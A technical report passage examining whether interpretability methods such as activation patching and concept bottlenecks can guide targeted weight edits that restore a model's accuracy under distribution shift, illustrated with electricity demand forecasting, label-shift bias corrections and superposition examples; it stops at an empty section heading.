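# Can interpretability guide targeted parameter edits that restore accuracy under distribution shift?

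## The proposal and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model learns regularities from past data and stays accurate only while they hold. For example, a neural network might forecast a country's hourly electricity demand for the coming day. In its training data, demand climbs steeply from six in the morning and peaks in the evening. The network learns this pattern along with many others, such as the effect of cold weather and the lower demand on Sundays. If people then start their days three hours later, the network still predicts the morning rise at six and its errors increase, although most of what it learned remains correct.

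Electricity demand has changed in this way before. During Italy's 2020 shutdown, demand at seven in the morning was still at its night level, while the evening peak remained, according to *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns* (2020). *Power and the Pandemic* (Buechler, Powell and colleagues, 2020) covers 58 countries and regions and reports that in the hardest-hit ones, workdays in April 2020 came to resemble weekends in earlier years. Rooftop solar panels have had a more lasting effect in Australia, where the lowest demand on the grid no longer always falls overnight, according to AEMO's *Swings and (demand) roundabouts*. Such changes make forecasts less accurate. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that French models that usually err by about 1%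 erred by around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown. California's grid operator over-forecast demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% a year later, according to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. This report examines a narrower proposal, which is to find the parts of the network that carry the hour-of-day pattern and change only those. If it worked, it would need less new data and computing than retraining, and would put less of the model's still-correct knowledge at risk. It can work only if the shift changes few regularities, few separable parameters carry them, localisation finds those parameters, their new values are known or can be learned from little data, and the rest of the model stays intact.

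### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on (the source data) and the data it is now used on (the target data). If x is the input and y is the output, the joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pair occurs. It can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the standard kinds of shift, each of which changes one factor and keeps the other fixed. The examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

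- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change and p(y|x) does not. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs meets cartoons of them.
- Label shift: the class frequencies p(y) change and p(x|y) does not. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.
- Concept shift: the relation p(y|x) itself changes. The same soft drink goes by another name in another part of the United States.

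*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists another category, sub-population shift, in which the data contain the same groups as before but in new proportions.

The forecaster faces concept shift. Its inputs (time, date and temperature) follow the same pattern as before, but demand at seven in the morning has changed. This classification depends partly on the model's inputs. If the model also had data on when people leave home, much of the same change would count as covariate shift, because demand given both the hour and the travel data would be more stable.

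Concept shift is also the hardest kind to repair. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. No number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the swap. Somebody has to supply correct answers from the new period or know independently what changed. Correct answers are easy to get for a demand forecaster, which can use the next day's meter readings, but they may take months to arrive for a model that reads medical scans.

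### Finding the component

A neural network passes numbers called activations through a series of layers. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out: a layer, a neuron, a weight matrix, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the input), or a direction in activation space (a particular combination of activations). Localisation is the search for the components that encode a given regularity.

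The standard tool is activation patching. Applied to the forecaster, it goes like this. Run the network on an input stamped noon and store the activation of every component. Run it on the same input stamped seven in the morning and note the forecast. Then repeat the seven o'clock run, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored noon value. If the forecast moves most of the way to the noon forecast, information about the hour passes through that component. If it barely moves, either the component does not carry the hour or some other component duplicates its work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods for large language models, write the effect as

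ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where F is the output of interest, o is the component's ordinary activation and õ is the value put in its place.

What patching reveals depends on the choice of the two inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", pasting them into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching of this kind identifies what differs between the two prompts but misses what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Each patch also requires another run of the network, so researchers with many components to check often screen them first with a gradient-based approximation that takes less compute.

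A circuit is a small set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. In this view, the network is a graph whose edges carry signals from one component to the next. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network still produces the behaviour when researchers block or replace the signals on all edges outside the circuit. One of their examples is a circuit in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, that completes "The official language of France is" with "French". A circuit is specific to one behaviour, one way of measuring it and one set of contrasting inputs, and changing any of these can produce a different circuit.

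The forecaster may not have a separate component for the hour of day. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural units of a network, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to stretch over several layers. A neuron in the forecaster that responds to early mornings might also respond to frost, and changing it to fit the new mornings would then damage the winter forecasts. Patching locates information while the network runs, but it does not show which weights to change or what values to give them.

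### Edits, interventions and partial tuning

Discussions of "fixing" a located component often run together three operations that need separate evidence.

A parameter edit is a lasting change to chosen weights. In the forecaster, it would change the weights that map the hour to demand so that the predicted morning rise comes at nine. An engineer can compute the new values directly or train only those weights. Zhang and colleagues write the general form as θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ, where θ is all the weights, Δθ is the change, and M is a mask that, in the simplest case, is 1 at the selected weights and 0 everywhere else. Training adjusts Δθ to minimise an error on the target behaviour plus a penalty, weighted by λ, for disturbing everything else.

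An activation intervention leaves the weights alone and changes a component's output each time the model runs, for instance by setting its hour signal back three hours. Turning the intervention off restores the original model, which is useful if the shift is temporary, as with a lockdown. In *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) used such an intervention under a time shift, on a forecaster they had trained to represent the hour of day in a known place.

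Partial tuning is further training in which only a chosen subset of the parameters may change. Engineers can choose the subset without interpretability, and they often tune the last layer because it is convenient. When they use localisation to choose the subset, partial tuning is the same operation as a trained parameter edit.

A successful intervention on a component is evidence that it controls the output, but a permanent change to nearby weights may not work as well. When tuning only part of a model succeeds, it suggests that changing a few weights is enough, not that interpretability was needed to find them. Zhang and colleagues rate weight changes as stronger and more durable than interventions, though they require more computation. They say the main danger is that the chosen subset misses the real mechanism, in which case training may fall short of its target or push the behaviour into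 other components.

### The alternatives

Any edit has to be compared with simpler remedies. Full retraining trains the whole model again on new data. Full fine-tuning takes less compute and continues training all the weights from their present values. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to W. LoRA has few parameters to learn and requires no localisation. Another option is to leave the network unchanged and correct its output. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this in semiconductor manufacturing, with two small correction terms that follow the latest errors.

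Correcting the input takes even less work. If the whole daily pattern shifts by three hours, an engineer can subtract three hours from the clock before passing it to the network, and no edit will do better. A targeted edit has more to offer when only part of the day shifts. In Italy, the morning rise came later but the evening peak remained, so a uniform correction would probably have improved the morning predictions and worsened the evening ones.

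The last alternative is to retrieve fresh information. A language model can look up a current document and read it along with the question. Similarly, a forecaster can use a new data feed. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) corrected load forecasts with data on people's movements, and needed very few observations from the pandemic to calibrate the correction.

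The French lockdown allows a direct comparison of several remedies. Obst and colleagues at the utility EDF used additive models, in which the forecast load is a sum of separate effects such as temperature, time of year and the previous day's load. They fitted one model for each half hour of the day. Before the lockdown, the average error was 1.39%.

| Remedy tried by Obst and colleagues | Error, 16 March to 15 April 2020 | Error, 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
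|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Fine-tune all coefficients | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Rescale the frozen effects, with a jump allowed at the lockdown date | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Rescale the frozen effects, with gradual drift allowed but no jump | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Rescale the frozen effects, with neither drift nor a jump allowed | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Treat every day as a Saturday (input correction) | 6.09% | 8.40% |

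Rescaling re-estimated only ten numbers in each model, and it did as well as adjusting every coefficient when the method let those numbers jump. That is encouraging for the proposal, but the gain depended on how freely the numbers could change. When they could drift gradually but not jump, the first month's error fell only to 3.66%, and when they could do neither, it barely fell. The Saturday correction did worse than leaving the model alone because it underestimated demand, even though the daily curves had come to look like Saturdays.

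The case is less encouraging about localisation. Additive models are readable by design, so nobody had to search for anything. When Obst and colleagues fine-tuned all the coefficients, perhaps surprisingly, only those on the previous day's and previous week's load changed appreciably; the temperature and calendar effects hardly changed. The hour of day had no component of its own because each half hour had a separate model, so a search for whatever carries the hour-of-day pattern would have returned all 48 models.

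### Who has voiced the hope

The general idea appears in both surveys. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that localising knowledge and capabilities may let fine-tuning work with fewer examples, because it would modify only the relevant parameters. They add that knowing which components contribute to a task could inspire new parameter-efficient training methods. Both suggestions are tentative, passing remarks in a long review. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that knowledge may sit in large, overlapping mechanisms that are hard to isolate, and that flaws in existing editing techniques indicate that researchers have yet to find the right components to edit.

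Zhang and colleagues are more confident. Their title describes a procedure, and they report that tuning a well-chosen subset of a model's weights often matches full fine-tuning. In some of the multilingual studies they survey, researchers made significant gains by updating less than 1% of the model. But they group applications under alignment, capability and efficiency, with no heading for restoring accuracy that a model lost because its data changed. Most of the tuning studies aim to give a model a new or stronger skill.

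### What a fair test needs

A small percentage of updated weights is not enough to support the proposal. A fair test reports five things.

A test of an edit should measure accuracy on target data that was not used to choose or train the edit. It should also measure how much accuracy the model keeps on source data. Under concept shift the old and new answers conflict, so a forecaster correctly edited for late mornings must get the old mornings wrong. The source data test should therefore cover what should have stayed the same, such as Sundays, cold snaps and, in the Italian case, evenings. If the old pattern may return, the test should also record how easily the edit can be undone.

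The amount of target data matters because it can reverse the ranking of methods, so the result of a single test can depend on its date. Because Italy locked down a week before France, Obst and colleagues also tried applying to the French model the adjustments that fine-tuning had made to an Italian one. On the first two days, with almost no French lockdown data to learn from, the adjusted model had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the unchanged model. From mid-April, its error was 6.09%, about twice that of the unchanged model.

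The total effort of a targeted edit has to include localisation, which takes patching runs, contrasting inputs and researchers' time. Retraining a small forecaster may take minutes, so searching for the right component can easily be more work than the training it saves. Localisation is easier to justify for a very large model, or for one that repeatedly needs the same kind of correction.

The last requirement is a matched random control, in which the same number of parameters, chosen at random, receive the same training. If the random set recovers as much accuracy as the located one, the benefit came from training fewer parameters, and the work of localisation was unnecessary. Sharkey and colleagues relay the complaint that interpretability researchers omit baselines that do not use interpretability and judge their tools by their own standards. They ask for comparison with other methods in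 all safety-relevant applications. The minimal evaluation framework that Zhang and colleagues propose pairs a measure of success with a check for side effects, which covers the first two requirements, but it does not cover the amount of data, the work localisation takes or a random control.

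## Theory: when changed data call for a change in few parameters

A random control shows whether the located parameters were a better choice than randomly selected ones, but not why changing a few parameters should ever be enough to restore accuracy. The usual explanation comes from research on causality and starts with the processes that generate the data.

### Few mechanisms change at once

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, treat every real-world distribution as a product of causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes, written as the probability of that variable given those causes. If PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of the variable Xᵢ, the causal factorisation is

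P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁|PA₁) × P(X₂|PA₂) × … × P(Xₙ|PAₙ)

One of their examples is a set of weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average temperature T. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal factorisation is P(A)P(T|A). Austrian and Swiss stations stand at different altitudes, so P(A) differs between the countries, but air cools with height in much the same way in both, so P(T|A) carries over. The factorisation P(T)P(A|T) is also mathematically valid, but neither of its factors can be relied on to carry over.

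Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. If mechanisms can change separately, a small disturbance will probably not affect all of them. Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the data usually alters only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Economists had similar ideas much earlier. Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a causal model leaves the rest valid, and Herbert Simon identified the true causal order as the one that stays the same under the right kind of intervention.

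A small calculation shows why the order of the factors matters. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it rains on 20% of days, and that someone opens an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then the weather changes and it rains on half of all days, while the person's habits stay the same.

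| Stored number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Causal order: chance of rain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Causal order: chance of an umbrella if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal order: chance of an umbrella if it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse order: chance of an umbrella | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Reverse order: chance of rain if there is an umbrella | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Reverse order: chance of rain if there is no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.10 |

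Both models described the old weather perfectly, but updating the causal one takes one new number, while updating the reverse one takes three, because by Bayes' rule both reverse factors depend on the chance of rain. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove more generally that, with two variables, a change in either causal factor alters both reverse factors. The proof assumes that no hidden variable influences both variables within an environment, and that effects do not happen to cancel out.

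### What happens to the unchanged parts in training

Bengio and colleagues apply this to learning. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that parameter. They prove that when only the chance of rain changes, the expected gradient on the umbrella parameters is zero, because those parameters already have the best values for a relationship that still holds. On average, then, the new data do not change them. The proof requires that the module learned its relationship correctly from the source data, that it takes the true causes as its inputs, and that the relationship itself has not changed.

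The causal model's advantage grows with the number of values each variable can take. If each can take N values and only the cause's distribution changes, the causal model has N − 1 parameters to relearn and the reverse model has N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 against 99. Bengio and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times and found that the causal model typically adapted faster. Most of its lead came in the first 10 to 20 examples, and both models eventually did equally well. The causal model therefore helps mainly when target data are scarce, as in the first days of a lockdown. The theory also gives a reason to freeze the unchanged parameters, since their gradient is zero only on average and any small batch of new examples will still change them.

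Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) made the main correction to this argument in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. They call the parameter-counting argument "not rigorous" because the known guarantees for this type of training typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. If the cause's distribution changes, the causal model still has a clear advantage, because the squared distance is at least K times greater for the reverse model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. If the effect's mechanism changes, the reverse model can adapt faster, and it did in simulations with K = 20 that drew distributions the same way as the 2019 paper. The intervention made the effect independent of its cause, so the causal model had to change only one mechanism but had to overwrite all 20 rows of it. *Adaptation Speed Analysis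 for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) reports the same reversal. With an even mix of both kinds of change, the causal model still adapted faster in Le Priol and colleagues' simulations.

The change affecting the electricity forecaster is the less favourable kind, because the hour influences demand and demand given the hour has changed. If the model were a table with one row per hour, a later start to the morning would alter only a few rows. But a change in one mechanism does not guarantee a small change in the parameters.

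### Two exact edits

In some cases the right edit follows from algebra. One is label shift. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a disease from equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and a clinic then uses it on a population in which one in ten is ill but the symptoms are the same. The last layer computes a score for each class, including a constant called the bias, and the class probabilities are proportional to e raised to those scores. Let p_k be the share of class k in the source data and q_k its share in the target data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the correction that follows from Bayes' rule: multiply each predicted probability by q_k/p_k, then rescale so that they sum to one. Multiplying a probability by a factor is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to the score. The whole edit is therefore

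new bias of class k = old bias of class k + ln(q_k/p_k)

For the ill class this adds ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and for the healthy class ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59. Only the difference between them matters, which is ln(1/9), or about −2.20. For a patient the network scored at 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for ill and 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 for healthy. A patient scored at 0.9 falls to 0.5. With two classes, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes, the correction is equivalent to moving the decision threshold, here from 0.5 to 0.9. The clinic could do that without access to the network's internals.

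The edit is exact only if P(x|y) is unchanged, the original outputs are calibrated and the new class shares are known. If the outputs are calibrated, half of all patients scored at 0.5 are ill. Neural networks are often over-confident, and the edit does not correct this. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the edit leaves an error in the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) the same size. If the true probability was 0.6 where the network gave 0.5, the correct probability in the clinic is 0.14, but the edited network gives 0.10. The standard fix for over-confidence, dividing all scores by one constant, prepares the network poorly for this edit, possibly because it leaves systematic errors in particular classes; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes a version that adds a separate bias for each class and works better. The new class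 shares are easier to obtain. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* estimates them from unlabelled target cases by finding the shares that best fit the classifier's predictions on those cases.

The other exact edit is an illustration worked out on paper, with no experiment behind it. A forecaster receives the time t, in hours, as the pair (cos ωt, sin ωt), with ω = 2π/24. The pair goes once round a circle each day, which puts 23:00 next to midnight. A neuron with reading weights (a, b) computes a cos ωt + b sin ωt. Now the clock starts to run h hours ahead, so the network receives the pair for t + h, which is the correct point on the circle turned by the angle ωh. Turning the weights by the same angle cancels the error:

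a′ = a cos ωh − b sin ωh
b′ = a sin ωh + b cos ωh

For h = 6 the angle is 90 degrees, and the weights (2, 0) become (0, 2). Before the shift, the neuron computed 2 cos ωt. With the fast clock and the new weights, it computes 2 sin(ωt + 90°), which is again 2 cos ωt. At true midnight, for example, the clock shows six, so the input is (0, 1). The old weights give 0, and the new ones give the correct output, 2.

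The edit works in a network of any depth, as long as the time enters only through these two numbers and the engineer rotates the weights of every neuron that takes them as input. A first layer of 500 neurons would have 1,000 such weights, but all of them rotate by the same angle, so the only unknown is h. The same problem arises, with h = 3, when a population does everything three hours later. Subtracting h from the clock time gives the same result with less work, as it does for any shift of the whole day.

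### The five conditions

Both edits work because the cases meet all five conditions for a targeted edit.

| Condition | Label shift | Fast clock |
|---|---|---|
| The shift changes few regularities | Only the class shares change | Only the clock's offset changes |
| Few separable parameters carry them | One bias per class | Two weights per neuron that reads the clock |
| Localisation finds those parameters | They are in the output formula | They are attached to the clock inputs |
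| The new values are known or learnable from little data | The shares are known, or unlabelled cases reveal them | One number, h, fixes them all |
| The rest of the model is left intact | The evidence from x counts as before | The weights on temperature and calendar stay the same |

Neither case required interpretability, because the edit location was clear from the network's design: the output for label shift and the input for the clock. A theorem about two-layer networks, from research on training one chosen block of layers, makes a similar division. Interpretability would be needed for regularities located between the input and the output, where each condition can fail.

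### When many things change, or seem to

Perry and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift a hypothesis, "not a fact", and say it is hard to verify. Whether it holds also depends on the choice of variables. They argue that no mechanism ever changes at the level of microscopic physics, while every mechanism changes when there are only a few crude variables, because so many causes go unmeasured. They expect sparse changes at some level of detail between these extremes. For the forecaster, "people get up later" is one change, but in a model whose only variables are clock time and temperature, it appears as different changes at six, seven, eight and nine o'clock.

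Unmeasured causes can also make a sparse change look dense. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes shifts in the underlying mechanisms from shifts that appear in the data when some causes are hidden or the sample is selective. Every underlying shift appears in the data, but some shifts in the data come from a hidden source. The paper therefore treats variables that repeatedly shift together as likely to share a hidden source.

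### When the network does not follow the causes

Even if only one mechanism in the world changes, a trained classifier may have no single part that corresponds to it, because classifiers often predict causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and a new variant lowers the first figure to 50%. If symptoms are independent given the illness, the ideal classifier adds a bias and one weight for each symptom present. Only two parameters then need to change: the weight on fever halves from 2.77 to 1.39, and the bias rises by 0.92. If the new variant is instead milder overall, every weight may have to change, because severity is a single mechanism that affects every symptom. Biology has many such cases. In the gene model of *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026), a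 shift in one gene's mechanism can change the average activity of many genes downstream.

Ordinary training does little to favour the causal factorisation. The rain model and the umbrella model fitted the old data equally well. More generally, independent samples from one fixed distribution do not determine which of two variables is the cause without further assumptions, as Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*. The network also has to represent the causal variables separately. When Bengio and colleagues considered a model that receives an even mixture of cause and effect (the two axes rotated by 45 degrees), the causal order no longer gave any advantage.

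### When one weight serves several regularities

A regularity may also share its parameters with others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It makes the features overlap, but the overlap does less harm when they seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need directions with less overlap. Every input to the forecaster has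 an hour, so the hour may be represented with less overlap, which would make it somewhat easier to edit without affecting other features.

When two features overlap, an edit meant for one can also change the effect of the other. Suppose the forecaster has a layer of two activations, in which "early morning" is the direction (1, 0) and "frost" is (0.6, 0.8), and the output weights (4, 2) convert the activations into gigawatts. Early morning then adds 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4 gigawatts, and frost adds 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Now suppose people start getting up later, so early morning should add only 1 gigawatt. The smallest edit that achieves this lowers the first weight from 4 to 1. Frost then adds only 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 gigawatts, so the forecast is 1.8 gigawatts too low whenever there is frost, even outside the early morning.

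An engineer who knows the frost direction can avoid this by using the weights (1, 4.25), which give 1 for early morning and 4 for frost. Adding a third feature, "Sunday", in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) creates true superposition, because there are now more features than dimensions. Sunday lowers predicted demand by 0.8 gigawatts with the original weights, but raises it by 2.8 with the weights that protect frost. No pair of weights can correct the mornings and leave both frost and Sundays alone, because keeping the effects of frost and Sundays unchanged fixes both weights at their original values.

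The damage to frost is the overlap times the size of the edit, 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive the same rule for a common method of editing facts in language models. They measure the overlap after a rescaling that evens out the variation in the model's activations. The side effect is zero only if the two representations are at right angles. They found overlap in every layer of the GPT-2, Llama, Pythia and GPT-J models they examined, but most of the overlaps were close to zero, and larger models had less overlap.

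Researchers don't yet know how far superposition explains real networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what generalises from their toy models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a neuron with several unrelated meanings does not prove superposition. The explanation hardly matters for an edit, because changing a shared weight does the same damage whatever caused the sharing.

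### When the place or the size of the change is unknown

Data alone cannot always identify what changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) points out that two different shifts can turn the same old distribution into the same new one, so even perfect knowledge of both distributions may not identify the shift. Under stronger assumptions, it can be possible to identify what changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the source data to match the target on one candidate set of variables after another, looking for the smallest set that accounts for the shift. This produces a list of variables in the data, and the model weights that process them must still be found separately. Those weights may have to be located again after further training, because circuits can move.

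Editing the right parameter helps little if the new value is wrong. If the clock is three hours fast and an engineer corrects for six, the forecasts are still three hours off, in the other direction. The same holds for class frequencies. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares a correction for the source frequencies with a default that assumes nothing about them. The correction gave higher accuracy when the frequencies had shifted and lower accuracy when they had not.

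The value is easy to learn from data if the change has a simple form. With noise-free readings in the clock example, one output usually leaves two candidates for h, and a second is normally enough to choose between them. If the morning moves but the evening does not, as in Italy, no value of h is right. The network then needs a new daily curve, so the engineer has to learn several numbers from the same few days of data.

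### Support for the hypothesis

Much of the support for sparse mechanism shift comes from methods that assume it and get sensible results. Perry and colleagues' algorithm picks the candidate causal graph that requires the fewest factors to change between environments. On laboratory data for 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, the arrows in its graph mostly matched the accepted network. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies the hypothesis to social surveys by giving each mechanism a small prior chance of shifting in a new domain. These results show that the assumption is useful, but they are weaker evidence that it is true, because the methods would favour sparse explanations even if it were false.

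Work on identifiability, the study of what data can determine in principle, has made the requirements more precise. Reizinger and colleagues prove that for two variables, variation in the cause alone or in the mechanism alone is enough to identify which is the cause. The requirements are stricter when some variables are hidden. One result they cite requires a separate intervention on each hidden variable alone, and most results in the field assume unlimited data. A grid operator who has seen one lockdown has only one change to learn from, and it probably affected several things at once.

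The most direct test of sparse adaptation in a neural network uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current one. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer with a penalty on the number of links between objects and compared it with an ordinary transformer. On a modified version of the video game Pong, the two predicted about equally well, with errors of 8.60 for the sparse model and 8.83 for the ordinary one. But measured against the true causal links, the sparse model had 1.51 wrong or missing links on average and the ordinary transformer had 6.37, even with the most favourable cut-off for what counts as a link. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has the causal structure an edit would need.

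After five example sequences from a changed environment, the sparse model also had lower errors than the fine-tuned ordinary transformer. If the change had appeared in training, the model often did as well as if it had been given the identity of the change. Lei and colleagues kept the weights fixed and fitted only one extra input, an "intervention token" that represents the change. They had prepared the network for this by training it on many altered environments, with labels to tell them apart, and in the two simulated games they also supplied the outlines of the objects. An ordinary forecaster has had no such preparation. Lei and colleagues also expect that if a ball began to teleport, there might be no token to describe the change, whereas a fine-tuned model would learn the new behaviour given enough data.

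## Experiments on networks built so that the location is known

Lei and colleagues prepared their world model for change by training it with an extra input. Engineers can also prepare a network by choosing before training which part will carry a given regularity. If that works, nobody has to search for the location later, and an experiment can test separately whether changing that part restores accuracy and leaves everything else alone.

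### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people can understand, then uses only those concepts to produce its answer, as the survey *What's in the Bottle* describes. For example, a model that names animals in photographs might first score each picture for "stripes", "fin" and "dots". If it scores shadows as stripes, a user can correct that score and the answer will change accordingly.

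The design has two known weaknesses. The list of concepts may leave out something the task requires, which lowers accuracy. The scores can also contain information about things other than their concepts, which researchers call leakage. If the "stripes" score also depends on how dark the photograph is, and the second stage has learned to use this, correcting the score for stripes will disturb how the model handles dark photographs.

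Few researchers have applied the idea to forecasting, because a demand curve has no obvious equivalent of stripes. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize work on time-series models for explaining internal computations without addressing whether they match how a person would reason about the subject. Van Sprang and colleagues used the hour of day and the forecast of a simple linear model, two concepts that suit almost any time series. They also relaxed the design so that the network does not have to compute its answer from the concepts alone. Training instead rewards the network for making certain parts of itself resemble the concepts.

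### A forecaster with an hour-of-day part

They started from Autoformer, a transformer for long-range forecasting. Its encoder reads past values and their timestamps, and its decoder produces the forecast, usually for the next 96 time steps. The version they built has three encoder layers, and the middle one is the bottleneck. They divided it into three parts:

- The linear part should resemble the output of an autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones.
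- The hour part should resemble the hour of day.
- The free part can learn anything that helps the forecast.

Van Sprang and colleagues built two versions. The three parts are attention heads in the attention version and slices of the feed-forward block's output in the feed-forward version. The feed-forward block is the simpler unit that follows attention in each layer. A transformer normally adds each block's input to its output through a residual connection. Information about the hour could bypass the bottleneck through this connection, so they removed it at the bottleneck.

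To measure resemblance they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when time steps that look alike in one set of activations also look alike in the other. Let X be a table with one row per time step and one column per activation in the part. Let Y be the corresponding table for the concept, and subtract the mean from every column. The newest version of the study, by van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026), in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, gives the formula as

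CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 0 means no similarity, and 1 means that the two tables are the same apart from rotation and scale. If each has only one column, CKA is the squared correlation between them.

Training minimises a weighted sum of forecast error and dissimilarity:

loss = (1 − α) × MSE + α × (1 − mean CKA)

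MSE is the mean squared error of the forecast, the mean CKA is the average of the CKA scores for the two concepts, and α was 0.3 in the main experiments. On electricity data, for example, the feed-forward version had a test error of 0.207. Its CKA scores in the 2024 paper were 0.61 for the linear part and 0.77 for the hour part, so the loss is 0.7 × 0.207 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.69), or about 0.24.

In the 2026 version, van Sprang and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The data were a sum of three waves, and each of three attention heads had to learn one of them. With α at 0.8, the heads scored 0.93, 0.97 and 0.37. Random noise made up more than half of the third wave's variance, so even a head that carried only the clean wave would have scored about 0.44.

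### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The table gives the mean squared errors that van Sprang and colleagues reported on six standard data sets. Lower is better. The bottleneck versions include the free part.

| Data | Attention version | Feed-forward version | Similar model without bottleneck | Original Autoformer | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.497 |
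| Road traffic | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0.006 |
| Influenza-like illness | 3.586 | 3.661 | 3.405 | 3.483 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

They reasonably conclude that the bottleneck leaves performance mostly unaffected, but the two cases in which it seems to help a lot are doubtful. On electricity, the model without a bottleneck had an error of 0.280, but this varied widely over five runs (a standard deviation of 0.165), and the ordinary model scored 0.202 in another set of runs. On traffic, the feed-forward version's score of 0.393 ± 0.013 may be a copying error. The same results give an identical figure for the attention version's mean absolute error, which is a different measure, and the feed-forward version scored 0.627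 without its free part.

The linear model had the lowest error on four of the six data sets, and for forecasting exchange rates it would be a better choice than an edited transformer. Its weather score is hard to believe, though. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) reports an error of 0.148 on weather for a small modern transformer forecasting the same number of steps, about 25 times the linear model's error. The linear model was probably solving an easier version of the task. On electricity, where the linear model did worst, Yıldırım's transformer reached 0.130 with only one layer, though its set-up differed. Autoformer is therefore not the strongest forecaster for testing an edit.

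### Setting the clock wrong

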